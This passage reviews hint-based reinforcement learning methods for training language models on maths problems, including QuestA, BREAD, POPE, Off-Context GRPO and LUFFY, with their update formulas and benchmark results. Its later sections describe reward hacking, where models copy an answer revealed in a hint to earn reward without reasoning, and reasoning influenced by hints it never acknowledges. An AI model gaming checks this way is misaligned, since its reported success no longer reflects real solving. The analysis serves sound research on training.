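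The paper makes a small error in the exponent when it sets $\delta' = \delta^{1/2-\varepsilon}$ for some positive $\varepsilon$. Multiplying the two probabilities then gives the model a greater than $\delta$ chance of solving the problem without a hint, which contradicts the first theorem's assumption. With an exponent of $1/2+\varepsilon$, the theorems are compatible, and the number of attempts needed with a hint is slightly more than the square root of the number needed without one.

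The first property matters because the hint won't be there after training. If the model would find the first step only once in a million attempts, perfecting the second step still leaves it with a one-in-a-million chance of solving the problem without the hint. The condition makes more sense as a requirement that the model could reach the same idea in some form, since the formal version of the theorem treats a hint as a set of possible solutions. Applying it to the exact wording would be unreasonable, because a 200-token hint whose tokens each have probability 0.9 has a total probability of only about $7 \times 10^{-10}$.

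A bigger limitation is that the second theorem assumes that learning with the hint carries over to the plain problem. Its model is a lookup table with a separate adjustable number for every pair of problem and solution. When sampling with the hint finds a correct solution, the update directly raises the probability of that solution for the plain problem. QuestA instead trains on the prompt with the hint in it, and a neural network might learn to finish solutions without learning to start them. Evidence that training with hints improves success without them therefore has to come from experiments.

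*BREAD* includes a toy problem in which the model could never write the hint but still benefits from it. A walker starts at 0 and moves one place left or right at random until it reaches a distant number $K$ or runs out of moves. The expert gets there in $T$ large jumps, which the walker can't copy. Suppose $K$ is 1,000, the expert makes 100 jumps of 10, and a walk may last at most 50,000 moves. The theory in *BREAD* puts the walker's chance of reaching 1,000 from 0 at less than 1 in 10,000. If the walker instead starts at the expert's last stop before the goal, then at the one before that, and so on, 10 walks per stop are enough to build a complete route with probability above 99%. The finished route has none of the expert's jumps, but the walker does need its own way of reaching the places that the hint reaches. However, the algorithm in this proof stores successful routes and replays them,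 which is much simpler than updating a language model.

### How much of QuestA's gain comes from the hints

QuestA's main results compare Nemotron-1.5B before and after training. Its score rose from 61.77% to 72.50% on AIME 2024, from 49.50% to 62.29% on AIME 2025, and from 31.56% to 41.67% on HMMT 2025, another mathematics competition. But the trained model had received both hints and more reinforcement learning, so this comparison can't separate their effects. An appendix isolates the effect of hints by comparing QuestA with a run that used the same problems and schedule but no hints. The average in the table also includes two other sets of competition problems, and every test used prompts without hints.

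| Training of Nemotron-1.5B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.77 | 49.50 | 31.56 | 53.14 |
| 2,000 steps, no hints | 69.48 | 59.79 | 38.85 | 60.44 |
| 2,000 steps, 50% hints | 67.18 | 59.38 | 39.17 | 60.26 |
| 100 steps at 50%, then 1,900 at 25% | 72.50 | 62.29 | 41.67 | 63.26 |

The hinted run gained 10.1 points on average and the run without hints gained 7.3, so the hints added 2.8 points. They also saved time, as the hinted run had already reached 61.05 after 1,100 steps. This is decent evidence that the hints helped, though the choice of problems may have favoured them. Li and colleagues chose problems that were suitably hard with a hint, and Yu and colleagues later found that Nemotron failed all 8 attempts without a hint on 41% of 8,800 problems from QuestA's training data. A run without hints might do better on problems chosen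 to suit it.

Training with 50% hints throughout was no better than training without hints. The successful run spent 95% of its steps on 25% hints, which had barely changed the difficulty of the problems in the earlier test. One reading is that strong hints help briefly at the start, after which the model can learn from problems almost as hard as the originals. Li and colleagues report that the entropy of the 50% run began to fall after about 100 steps, so they switched to 25% hints at that point to keep the model from becoming overconfident. But the switch also brought in a new selection of problems. If the 50% run had only about 1,850 problems, it would have repeated each one more than a hundred times, which could explain its weaker result. A further stage without hints brought no gain.

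The model trained with hints also had higher pass@k than the one trained without them at every $k$, and the gains from training without hints shrank as $k$ grew. Li and colleagues suggest that without hints, training concentrates on problems that have become easy and the model grows overconfident, an explanation much like ray interference. After training with hints, the number of problems that Nemotron never solved in 32 attempts fell from 5 to 2 on AIME 2024 and from 6 to 3 on AIME 2025, out of 30 problems each. Li and colleagues don't compare these counts with the run without hints, and Nemotron may already have been able to occasionally solve some of the newly solved problems before training.

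Plain training can match QuestA if it has the right data and enough steps. In *JustRL*, He, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter starting model with ordinary GRPO on DAPO's 17,000 problems, without hints or filtering by difficulty. After 3,440 steps it averaged 64.32% on nine benchmarks, compared with 63.81% for QuestA. They estimate that QuestA used 2.4 times as much computation, at 260 billion tokens against 110 billion. The estimate counts every rollout at its maximum length and assumes that QuestA discarded half of its groups. Without that second assumption, QuestA's total would be about 130 billion, so the two amounts of computation may be fairly close. Because the datasets differ, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hints.

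### Results for GHPO, BREAD and StepHint

GHPO's main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B and six benchmarks, five in maths and one in science. After training on 8,890 problems of medium difficulty, the model averaged 44.2% with GHPO and 39.8% with GRPO. After training on a harder set of 18,300 problems that included the first set, it averaged 44.2% with GHPO and 40.9% with GRPO. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which starts out stronger at maths, averaged 50.8% with GHPO and 47.3% with GRPO after training on the harder set.

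These gains are less solid than they look from the averages. In the first comparison, more than two-thirds of the improvement came from two tests, AMC 2023 and GPQA-Diamond, the science test. The 10-point gain on AMC is four more correct answers out of 40. Adding over 9,000 harder problems also did not raise GHPO's average, which is surprising because hints should help most on hard problems.

Liu and colleagues found that the model still needed part of the solution as a hint for about 60% of problems late in training. Some of these problems may have needed longer rollouts rather than a hint, because rollouts were capped at 2,048 tokens. Sampling a second group for 60% of problems also means generating about 1.6 times as many rollouts per step as GRPO does.

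BREAD's results vary a lot between settings. The table shows test accuracy for two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models on two datasets. The middle column shows the best of several runs that fine-tuned the model on expert solutions and then applied GRPO.

| Model and dataset | GRPO | Fine-tuning, then GRPO | BREAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, MATH | 59.0 | 77.4 | 78.8 |
| 3B, MATH | 68.1 | 84.6 | 84.3 |
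| 1.5B, NuminaMath-CoT | 34.7 | 35.6 | 36.1 |
| 3B, NuminaMath-CoT | 47.5 | 53.7 | 64.7 |

BREAD beat plain GRPO by a wide margin in three of the four settings. It had a clear advantage over fine-tuning followed by GRPO only with the 3-billion-parameter model on NuminaMath-CoT. There it matched the other method's final accuracy in a quarter of the training steps. Zhang, Huang and colleagues estimate that this saved about 75% of the computation, after counting the extra sampling. BREAD also needed expert solutions for only 37% of the problems.

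They then collected 500 problems on which the 3-billion-parameter model had failed three times, even after fine-tuning, and used 400 for training and 100 for testing. GRPO, fine-tuning and the two combined barely improved the model's results on the test problems, while BREAD improved them steadily. Three failures are only weak evidence that a problem is hard, since a model that solves a problem 20% of the time will fail three times in a row about half the time. Still, the poor results of the other methods suggest that many of the problems were hard for this model. Prefixes won't help with every problem, because a small model may be unable to follow an expert's argument even when given the whole solution.

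StepHint raised the average of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on six maths tests to 57.7%, compared with 52.6% for GRPO. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B the figures were 60.4% and 51.9%. These averages weight every problem equally, whereas GHPO's weight every test equally, so the two sets aren't comparable. StepHint used the same number of rollouts per problem as GRPO, but its groups also included solutions, mostly from stronger models, that GRPO didn't have. Some of the gain may come from imitating those solutions. Fine-tuning on them beat GRPO for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with an average of 54.8%, but did worse than GRPO for the Instruct model.

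Choosing the boundaries carefully accounts for only part of the improvement. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, cutting the solutions into four parts of roughly equal length gave 57.4%, and cutting them where a line break was likely gave 58.9%. Using one random prefix length per problem instead of three lowered the AIME 2024 score from 36.0% to 29.3%.

The number of plain rollouts in the group mattered far more. When Zhang, Lv and colleagues cut the solutions into six steps instead of four and kept the group at 12, only one plain rollout fit. After three passes through the data, the Instruct model scored 34.0% on MATH 500, compared with 80.8% with four steps and five plain rollouts. In *G2RPO-A*, Guo, Deng and colleagues likewise found that simply adding correct reasoning steps to a small model's rollouts brought limited gains, and they developed a method that adapts the amount of guidance during training.

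## Compute the update: which prompt to train on, and why strong hints destabilise it

When a hint leads to correct answers in an all-incorrect group, the new rollouts come from a prompt that contains the hint. To compute the update, the trainer must calculate the probability of each token in those rollouts given either the hinted prompt or the plain one. Using the hinted prompt keeps the data on-policy, but trains the model for a situation that never occurs in use. The plain prompt matches how the model will be used, but the model would probably not have written those rollouts without the hint.

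### One token, three updates

The model might give the token that opens the decisive step of a correct rollout probability $H = 0.9$ with the hint in the prompt and $P = 0.01$ without it. There are three ways to form the importance ratio, and the table shows what each does on the first update, before the parameters have changed.

| Ratio | Prompt the update trains | Starting value | Push on the token |
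|---|---|---|---|
| $H^{\text{now}}/H^{\text{then}}$ | Hinted | 0.9/0.9 = 1 | 0.10 |
| $P^{\text{now}}/H^{\text{then}}$ | Plain | 0.01/0.9 ≈ 0.011 | 0.011 |
| $P^{\text{now}}/P^{\text{then}}$ | Plain | 0.01/0.01 = 1 | 0.99 |

The push is how strongly the update raises the token's logit (the raw score the model converts into a probability) when the advantage is 1. It equals the ratio × (1 − p), where p is the token's current probability under the prompt being trained.

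When the hinted prompt is used in both places, the update is small because the model is already nearly certain of the token. The update also trains the model on the hinted prompt, so the token's probability of 0.01 without the hint rises only if the learning carries over to the unhinted prompt.

The mixed ratio, $P^{\text{now}}/H^{\text{then}}$, is true importance weighting. The token appears 90 times as often with the hint as without it, and each appearance gets one ninetieth of the weight, so on average the update matches that from sampling with the plain prompt. But plain sampling taught the model almost nothing about this problem, which is why the trainer added a hint.

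Using the plain prompt in both places leaves the mismatch uncorrected. The update weights the token as if the model had generated it without the hint, which gives it 90 times the correct weight.

Clipping further complicates true weighting. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a ratio of 0.011 in a wrong rollout is below 0.8, so the token gets no gradient. A token that the hint makes less likely, with probability 0.5 on the plain prompt and 0.05 on the hinted one, has a ratio of 10. Clipping removes its gradient in a correct rollout but not in a wrong one, where the gradient is ten times the normal size.

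### Keeping the hint in the prompt

HiLL, from *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026), trains a second model to write the hints. It samples from the hinted prompt and computes the loss on that same prompt. The paper describes this as a principle that several hint methods share, including POPE and the self-hinting method of Liao and colleagues.

POPE adds a safeguard by training on equal numbers of hinted and plain prompts. For each hard problem, Qu and colleagues try several evenly spaced prefixes of the solution and keep the shortest one with which the untrained model succeeds at least once. If none works, they use a random prefix shorter than a quarter of the solution. The plain prompts provide no training signal at first, but they start to produce useful groups if skills learned with the hint carry over to them.

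Qu and colleagues attribute the carry-over to the way reasoning models recheck earlier steps. When a model rechecks the hint's first steps, it gets practice continuing from points near the start of the problem, which it could plausibly reach without the hint. To test this, they told the model to continue from the partial solution without repeating or mentioning any of it. The model then solved more of the hinted problems and fewer of the unhinted ones. This supports their explanation, but some of the carry-over may have a simpler cause, ordinary imitation of the hint. A model that restates the hint writes those steps as part of its own rollout, so a correct answer reinforces them.

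Qu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on problems that it had failed 128 times in a row. Training without hints raised its success rate on those problems to 13.6% with one attempt and 32.9% with 16. Training with POPE raised it to 15.5% and 42.5%, measured on the plain prompts. On HMMT 2025, which was not in the training data, the model trained with POPE scored 37.8% with one attempt, against 31.0% for the model trained without hints. After fine-tuning on the full solutions, the model's success rate on the hard problems was 2.0%.

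*Off-Context GRPO* (Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) shows with a toy example that this carry-over isn't guaranteed. A model chooses between a shortcut that always works with the hint and never without it, and a robust method that works equally often either way, say 30% of the time. Training on hinted prompts favours the shortcut, which is useless once the hint is gone. A half-and-half mixture like POPE's still favours the shortcut, because it works 50% of the time on average, more than the robust method's 30%. But the toy model has to make the same choice with and without the hint. A real model can learn to take the shortcut only when it sees a hint, in which case the hinted half of the training does little harm or good.

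### Masking the prefix

A trainer can also put the prefix at the start of the model's answer and have the model continue from there. The trainer must then mask the prefix tokens out of the loss. Otherwise, a correct rollout would train the model to imitate the reference solution, and a wrong rollout would make the solution's correct opening steps less probable. PrefixRL, the method in *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), uses this mask.

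Agrawal and colleagues point out that masking changes which tokens receive a gradient but not what those tokens depend on. The prefix is still in the context for both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio, so the model still learns to finish solutions it didn't start.

They treat this as the same flaw as keeping a hint in the prompt, but there is a difference. In use, the model never sees a prompt containing the words "partial solution", but it does continue from a half-written answer whenever it writes the first half itself, and what it learned about continuing then applies directly. On this argument, PrefixRL should transfer better than POPE. However, PrefixRL did worse at all three model sizes in Agrawal and colleagues' own comparison, so the advantage may not matter much in practice.

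### Taking the hint out

Wang and colleagues sample with a hint but compute the gradient on the plain prompt, so that the model doesn't come to rely on hints. But in the first version of the paper, titled *HINT*, the ratio has the hinted prompt in both the numerator and the denominator, while the text below it restricts the policy prompt to the original problem. The revised version leaves unclear which prompt belongs in the denominator for hinted rollouts. Depending on that choice, the push on the example token is either 0.011 or 0.99. Their abstract hints should produce smaller gaps between the two prompts than a solution prefix would, so the ambiguity matters less for their method than for answer-level hints.

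Agrawal and colleagues trained on guided rollouts without the correction, treating them as if they had come from the plain prompt. The gradients grew early in training, the gap between the log-probabilities under the two prompts widened, and the reward eventually collapsed.

Wrong rollouts may be part of the reason strong hints destabilise training. In ordinary training, once the model learns to avoid a token, the token stops appearing in rollouts, so updates stop lowering its probability. When the hint is used for sampling but removed for the update, the token can keep appearing in failed attempts. Clipping limits how far each batch lowers the token's probability, but the ratio resets to 1 with each new batch, so later batches can lower it further. STaR also deleted its hints, but it never trained on failures, so it had no such updates.

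The collapse doesn't prove that the ratio has to be exact. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* derives a close relative of GRPO without assuming any particular source of training data. It recommends two other tools for off-policy data: regularising the updates, which limits how far they move the model, and choosing which data to train on. Agrawal and colleagues had switched off the penalty for drifting from the reference model, so their experiment doesn't show whether a penalty would have prevented the collapse.

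### What Off-Context GRPO corrects

Agrawal and colleagues' remedy, Off-Context GRPO, uses the mixed ratio, in which the numerator is the probability given the plain prompt and the denominator is the probability given the hinted prompt. For rollouts generated without a hint, the two prompts are the same, so the method reduces to GRPO.

Their theory uses a single ratio for each whole response and leaves out clipping. Let $p$ be the model's success rate on the plain problem and $q$ its success rate with the hint. Among hinted rollouts, the average ratio is $p/q$ for correct responses and $(1-p)/(1-q)$ for wrong ones. With $p = 0.001$ and $q = 0.5$, these are 0.002 and about 2. Agrawal and colleagues interpret this as a sensible way to assign credit, because it gives very little credit for successes that depend entirely on the hint and increases the penalty for failures despite it. They add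 that the failures still provide an update when $p$ is close to zero.

That last point is weaker than it sounds. Let $\bar s_+$ be the average gradient of the log-probability over correct responses from the plain prompt, and $\bar s_-$ the same average over wrong ones. Because the probabilities of all responses must add up to 1, $p\,\bar s_+ + (1-p)\,\bar s_- = 0$. Substituting this into the paper's formula for the expected update gives

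$$p(1-q)\,\bar s_+ - (1-p)\,q\,\bar s_- = p\,\bar s_+.$$

The hinted success rate $q$ no longer appears, and the expected update is exactly that of the plain problem, which is tiny when $p$ is 0.001 and zero when $p$ is zero. A perfect correction can make the update less noisy by replacing one large push on a rare success with many small ones, but it can't make the expected update any bigger.

Unlike the version in the theorem, the method that Agrawal and colleagues trained with applies the ratio to each token separately and clips it at 0.2. Suppose a correct response has 500 tokens, each with a ratio of 0.98. The ratio for the whole response is $0.98^{500}$, or about 0.00004, so under the theory the response would get almost no credit. In the token-level version, each token's update keeps 98% of its normal weight. This is probably why the method can learn from problems the model never solves,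 but it also means the theorem does not explain the gains.

Agrawal and colleagues also bound the variance of the correction for a single token. If each hint token changes the log-probability of the next output token by at most $\eta$, the variance for a hint of $n$ tokens is at most $e^{2n\eta}-1$. They conclude that trainers should use the shortest hint that works. The advice is reasonable, but the bound does little to guarantee low variance. With 100 hint tokens and $\eta = 0.05$, it is about 22,000. If one number in the hint raises a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.9, $\eta$ is at least 4.5 and the bound is too large to be useful.

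### Off-Context GRPO against training on the hinted prompt

For the experiments, Agrawal and colleagues chose MATH problems that each model had failed 64 times, which left 595 for the 7-billion-parameter (7B) model. They reimplemented the other methods in the same training system. The table shows average single-attempt accuracy without hints on three sets of maths problems. The 7B figures are averages over three runs, and the others come from a single run.

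| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 17.6 | 23.5 | 27.8 |
| PrefixRL | 16.4 | 23.4 | 28.4 |
| BREAD | 17.5 | 22.7 | 29.5 |
| POPE | 17.9 | 24.0 | 30.3 |
| Off-Context GRPO | 19.4 | 25.2 | 31.7 |

Off-Context GRPO scored highest at every model size. PrefixRL and BREAD scored below GRPO on the two smaller models, and Agrawal and colleagues argue from this that small models can't handle the mismatch between training with hints and use without them. However, POPE scored slightly above GRPO at those two sizes, and all of these differences are small given that the results come from single runs.

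Results on the training problems fit the theory less well. If the correction works by aiming the update at the plain problem, its benefit should appear first on the problems used in training. Yet the 3-billion-parameter model solved only 1.3% of its hard training problems per attempt after Off-Context GRPO, compared with 6.1% after POPE and 1.0% after GRPO. POPE was also slightly ahead on the training problems at the other two model sizes.

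The comparison may also have put POPE at a disadvantage. Agrawal and colleagues' prompt for partial solutions forbids the model to "repeat, copy, or paraphrase the reference text", and a similar instruction weakened transfer in Qu and colleagues' experiment. POPE probably ran with Agrawal and colleagues' instruction, because all the methods that chose hints before training used the same hinted dataset.

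On this evidence, the safer default is to keep the hint in the prompt and mix in copies of the same problems without it. The token-level correction is worth trying alongside this, particularly with small models. Dropping the hint from the prompt without correction is risky when the hint is part of a solution.

### Mixing in another model's solutions

*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces LUFFY, a method that adds complete solutions to the group without changing the prompt. Each group of 8 has seven rollouts from the model being trained and one correct solution by DeepSeek-R1. LUFFY computes advantages over all 8 without dividing by the standard deviation. If all seven of the model's own attempts fail, the external solution gets an advantage of 0.875 and each failure gets -0.125. The external solution's advantage falls to 0.375 if four of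 the seven succeed and to zero if all seven do, so the model imitates it most on the problems it fails most often.

The proper ratio for the external solution would divide the model's probability for each token by DeepSeek-R1's. Yan and colleagues set the denominator to 1, so they don't have to compute DeepSeek-R1's probabilities or reconcile two ways of splitting text into tokens. The ratio is then the model's probability for the token. Because this can never exceed 1, ordinary clipping would be lopsided, and they don't use clipping for the external solution.

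A token with probability 0.01 now has a ratio of 0.01, so training mostly reinforces the parts of the solution to which the model already assigned high probability and neglects the unfamiliar steps. Yan and colleagues observed that the model's entropy collapsed much faster than in ordinary training. To counter this, they pass the ratio through a shaping function, $f(x) = x/(x+\gamma)$ with $\gamma = 0.1$, whose slope is steep for small probabilities. The next table gives the resulting push on a token's logit for an advantage of 1.

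| Model's probability for the token | Without shaping | With shaping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.082 |
| 0.1 | 0.090 | 0.225 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.069 |
| 0.9 | 0.090 | 0.009 |

Shaping shifts the largest updates from tokens with probability 0.5 to tokens with probability about 0.08, though very unlikely tokens still get small updates. It is therefore a way to choose which tokens to imitate, and it moves the update further from true importance weighting. Yan and colleagues also prove that the unshaped method converges, but the proof requires clipping the ratios to fixed bounds, which they stopped doing for the external text.

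LUFFY's reported average gain over earlier RLVR methods is 6.4 points on six maths benchmarks with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It also trained Llama-3.1-8B on harder data where on-policy training had failed. But Qu and colleagues could not get LUFFY to train stably on their hard problems with human-written solutions. When Wang and colleagues ran it on Qwen2.5-7B, it averaged 38.1% on four maths benchmarks, against 40.0% for GRPO.

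The source of the solutions may explain part of the difference. DeepSeek-R1 writes long exploratory reasoning, much like what RLVR encourages, while human solutions tend to be terse and skip steps. The shaping constant is a less likely explanation, at least within a narrow range, because *Reuse your FLOPs* tried 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2 in its own LUFFY runs and also settled on 0.1.

### Measuring the mismatch

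Wang and colleagues propose three numbers for monitoring how well a model is absorbing off-policy data. For each token $i$, let $\ell_i$ be the logarithm of its importance ratio and let $w_i = |A_i|$, the size of its advantage. The effective update ratio (EUR) is the weighted share of tokens whose log-ratio is no further than $\delta$ from zero:

$$\text{EUR} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\mathbf{1}\{|\ell_i|\le\delta\}}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

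Update consistency (UC) is the weighted standard deviation of the log-ratios among the tokens inside that band, which form the set $\mathcal{I}$:

$$\text{UC} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i\in\mathcal{I}} w_i(\ell_i-\mu)^2}{\sum_{i\in\mathcal{I}} w_i}},$$

where $\mu$ is their weighted mean. Despite the name, a high value means that the updates are inconsistent. Affinity combines the two:

$$\text{Affinity} = \text{EUR}\cdot\exp\left(-\frac{\text{UC}}{\delta/2}\right).$$

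Suppose $\delta$ is 0.2 and five tokens with equal weights have ratios of 1, 1.1, 0.9, 1.05 and 0.011. The last is outside the band, so EUR is 0.8. The log-ratios of the other four have a standard deviation of about 0.075, and affinity is $0.8 \times e^{-0.75}$, or about 0.38.

Early in training, the EUR of methods that use answer-level hints fell to about 0.2, so tokens carrying roughly four-fifths of the advantage weight were outside the band. In the first version of the paper, the EUR of Wang and colleagues' method also dropped sharply early on, as did that of GHPO and LUFFY, but it settled at a higher level than theirs. In the revised version, the UC of BREAD and LUFFY rose quickly, while that of Wang and colleagues' method stayed close to GRPO's.

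Wang and colleagues also use affinity during training. Their revised version adds Affinity-Aware Policy Optimization (AAPO), which weights the training objective by affinity to keep the updates stable. If affinity is a single number for each batch, this works like a learning rate that changes from batch to batch, and it would not shift the balance between hinted and plain rollouts within a batch. A constant weight would have almost no effect, because their optimiser, AdamW, rescales gradients by their recent size. They give no value for $\delta$ or for $\lambda$, a coefficient in the AAPO objective, which makes both the curves and the method hard to reproduce.

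### How far to trust affinity

Wang and colleagues present EUR as the share of the learning signal that remains after clipping, but EUR treats both sides of the band alike, while real clipping depends on the sign of the advantage. With a band of roughly 0.8 to 1.2, EUR counts a token with a ratio of 1.5 in a wrong rollout as lost, yet GRPO does not clip it, and its gradient is 1.5 times the normal size. EUR also counts the example token, with a ratio of 0.011 in a correct rollout, as lost. Its gradient does nearly vanish, but because the ratio is tiny, not because of clipping. In most of their runs, Qu and colleagues set the lower clipping limit to 0 and the upper one to 5, so hardly any clipping took place, and EUR computed with a narrow band would include losses that never happened.

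The meaning of a low EUR also depends on which prompts the ratio uses. If the numerator and denominator use the same prompt, every ratio starts at 1 and so does EUR, even if the hint reveals the full solution. A fall to 0.2 would then mean that the model had changed a great deal over several updates on the same rollouts, and the remedy would be fewer updates per batch. If the numerator uses the plain prompt and the denominator uses the hinted one, EUR is low from the first update because it measures how much the hint changed the text, and the remedy is a weaker hint.

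Wang and colleagues connect UC to noisy gradients by assuming that a token's advantage and its log-ratio are uncorrelated. But training raises the ratios of tokens with positive advantages and lowers those of tokens with negative ones, which creates some correlation between the two.

High affinity doesn't show that a model is learning, either. If the learning rate is zero and the prompts match, every ratio stays at 1 and so does affinity. The accuracy results in the paper's first version also fit the measure only loosely. The affinity of Wang and colleagues' method approached GRPO's, while GHPO's was lower, but on four maths benchmarks with Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO scored 40.0%, GHPO 40.2% and Wang and colleagues' method 41.9%. Wang and colleagues introduced affinity together with the method it favours and reimplemented two of the competing methods themselves, so a test by another group would be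 stronger evidence. Until then, affinity is more useful for detecting problems within one run than for ranking methods.

### How hint strength affects stability

The evidence that stronger hints cause more instability is mostly indirect. Agrawal and colleagues found that, before training, the average success rate on hard MATH problems rose from 9% with no prefix to 79% with the whole solution. But their collapse experiment compares corrected with uncorrected updates rather than short prefixes with long ones. Wang and colleagues compare the stability of whole methods, which differ in hint length, in when they give hints, and in how they compute the update. QuestA changed the set of problems when it switched from 50% to 25% hints, so that switch doesn't isolate the effect of hint length either.

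A cleaner test would keep the problems and the update rule fixed, vary only the share of the solution shown, and record the gradient size and the ratios. It should include both choices of prompt, because the mechanism predicts different results. If the update uses the plain prompt, instability should grow with hint strength, because a stronger hint produces text further from what the model would have written without it. If the update keeps the hint in the prompt, the ratios start at 1 for any hint, so a strong hint should not destabilise training through the ratios, though it may still teach the model the wrong thing.

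## How a revealed answer turns into copying

A model given a strong hint may copy the answer, learn skills that work only when the hint is present, or memorise the solutions to particular training problems. Papers on hints tend to group these failures under names like "shortcut learning" and "reward hacking", although evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

### Three outcomes and how to tell them apart

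The word problem about coloured balls, whose answer is 14.35%, can illustrate all three.

| Outcome | What the model does | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Ends with 14.35% because the prompt gives that number | Put a wrong answer in the hint, and the model repeats it |
| Dependence | Correctly adds and divides the totals in the hint, but can't find those totals alone | Success is high with the hint and low without it, even when the hint leaves out the answer |
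| Memorisation | Answers 14.35% with no hint, because it has stored the solution | Give the first team 80 players instead of 72, and the model still answers 14.35% (the right answer is now 15.33%) |

The wrong-answer test needs a comparison with the model before training with hints, since that model may already follow a stated answer. Copying and dependence both make a model succeed more often with the hint than without it, so this gap, which hint reliance expresses on a logarithmic scale, can't distinguish between them.

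The outcomes also differ in how much harm they do. A model that copies only when it sees an answer may do as well on plain prompts as it did before, in which case training has wasted little more than some rollouts. Dependence can lead to something useful, because finishing a solution is a skill the model can build on once it learns to start one. Memorisation is the easiest to mistake for success, because it raises unaided scores on the training problems.

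Reading the rollouts is an unreliable way to detect copying, since it can produce both false positives and false negatives. Chen and colleagues print two attempts at the value of $\sqrt{9+8\cos 20^\circ}-\sec 20^\circ$, which is 3. A model trained with plain GRPO, which had never seen a hint, wrote that it had omitted the simplification "for brevity" and gave the answer 2. A missing derivation therefore doesn't prove that the model copied its answer. A model trained with abstract hints calculated a decimal value of 2.9998, guessed that the exact value was 3, and then confirmed the guess with a trigonometric identity. A model with the number 3 in its prompt could have written nearly the same confirmation, and it would have been just as valid.

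A shown answer can also shape the reasoning without any one sentence revealing its influence. *Thought Branches* (2025) studied reasoning that a hint had influenced but that didn't acknowledge the hint, using 40 problems from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. It moved the opening sentences of this reasoning onto a prompt without the hint and let the model continue. The more sentences it moved, the more often the model arrived at the hinted answer, and the rate usually rose gradually, with no jump at a particular sentence. Models with a hint also wrote "Wait" 30% less often, so they seem to have reconsidered less. If the same happens during training, it could weaken transfer from hinted to plain prompts, much of which Qu and colleagues attribute to rechecking earlier steps.

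### Copying earns the same reward as reasoning

Since the reward depends only on the final answer, a rollout that copies the answer from the prompt gets the same reward of 1 as a rollout that derives it. Copying is also much more reliable on a problem that a whole group of plain rollouts has just failed. Suppose 8 new rollouts all have the answer in the prompt, and 5 copy it while 3 try to solve the problem and fail. Each copy gets an advantage of +0.77 and each failed attempt gets -1.29. Copying becomes more likely the next time an answer appears in the prompt, and this continues until all 8 rollouts copy. Every advantage is then zero, so the rollouts no longer reinforce copying.

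Chen and colleagues' method, NuRL, takes away that stopping point. When every plain rollout fails, it samples a new group in which all but one of the rollouts see the hint. The remaining rollout gets the plain problem, which makes it less likely that the whole group will be correct and teach nothing. Now suppose that the hint is the bare answer, that all 7 hinted rollouts copy it, and that the unaided one fails. The average reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so the advantages are

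$$\frac{1-0.875}{0.331}\approx +0.38 \quad\text{for each copy,}\qquad \frac{0-0.875}{0.331}\approx -2.65 \quad\text{for the unaided attempt.}$$

Training keeps reinforcing copying even after every hinted rollout copies the answer. In a group of eight with one unaided attempt, that attempt may be the only one with any reasoning in it, yet its negative advantage is seven times as large as each copy's positive advantage. In the original all-incorrect group, the same attempt would have had an advantage of zero. With groups of 16, each copy's advantage is +0.26 and the unaided attempt's is -3.87.

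If the unaided attempt also succeeds, all 8 rollouts are correct and every advantage is zero, so training does not reinforce the model's solution to a problem it had just failed 8 times. As long as all the hinted rollouts copy the answer successfully, the unaided one can receive a negative advantage but never a positive one.

The effect of training on rollouts that copy the answer depends on which prompt the update uses. If each rollout keeps the prompt it came from, these rollouts make the model more likely to copy when an answer is visible, and the only update for the plain prompt is the large penalty. If the trainer removes the hint before computing the update, they instead make the model more likely to answer "14.35%" to the plain ball problem with little or no working, which would be memorisation.

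The design can still work with abstract hints, which NuRL mainly uses. An abstract hint contains no answer for the model to copy, so some hinted rollouts will usually fail, and an unaided success can then earn a positive advantage.

A warning such as Chen and colleagues' "Do not blindly accept it" doesn't change the incentives, because the checker can't detect whether the model complied. Repeating the revealed answer guarantees the reward, while following the instruction risks reaching a wrong answer.

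### What happens as the hint reveals more

The most direct evidence on disclosure is Chen and colleagues' September 2025 comparison of four hint types. They trained with each type and tested without hints. Abstract hints gave the highest accuracy. Giving the first 25% of the solution steps helped slightly less, explanations did worse, and the bare answer severely reduced accuracy. They attribute this reduction to the model learning to output the answer it had been given, though they describe the behaviour without counting how often it happened.

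The paper concludes that accuracy falls as a hint discloses more about the answer. But the explanation, which contains the most information, did less harm than the bare answer. This result makes more sense if the harm depends on how easily the model can use the hint to earn reward without solving the problem. By that standard, the bare answer is the worst possible hint, because it supplies exactly what is needed to pass the check and no method for the model to learn.

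The explanations also replaced failed rollouts instead of appearing in the prompt, so the model had no visible answer to copy, which makes the comparison less clear. The problem was in how the explanations were written. Chen and colleagues report that they often included remarks that the answer was a certain number, so a different method must be needed. A model trained on such text learns to correct its reasoning by checking an answer it won't have when it is used.

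The result for partial solutions is mild. Across the paper's three main models, abstract hints that the model wrote for itself beat plain GRPO by only 0.8 to 1.8 points on average, and partial solutions fall between the two. The comparison also tests only one prefix length, a quarter of the solution's steps. A prefix that short seldom includes the final answer and leaves most of the work undone, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen with a prefix of 75% or 90%, where the model may have only a line of arithmetic left.

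Another experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that hints can do harm even when they contain no answer to copy. They took Llama-3.2-3B, which had stopped improving under GRPO, and continued training it with abstract hints on every problem instead of only those where all the rollouts had failed. It scored 53.1% on MATH 500, compared with 56.9% for plain GRPO. Copying is an unlikely explanation, since the instructions for writing the hints ruled out the answer and any detailed steps. Dependence on hints is more plausible, because the model got help with problems it could already solve and so had less practice solving them alone.

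### Rising reward, flat accuracy

Wang and colleagues plot the training reward of a method with answer-level hints next to its accuracy on MATH 500. The reward rises sharply while the accuracy stalls. They call this the "Illusion of High Rewards".

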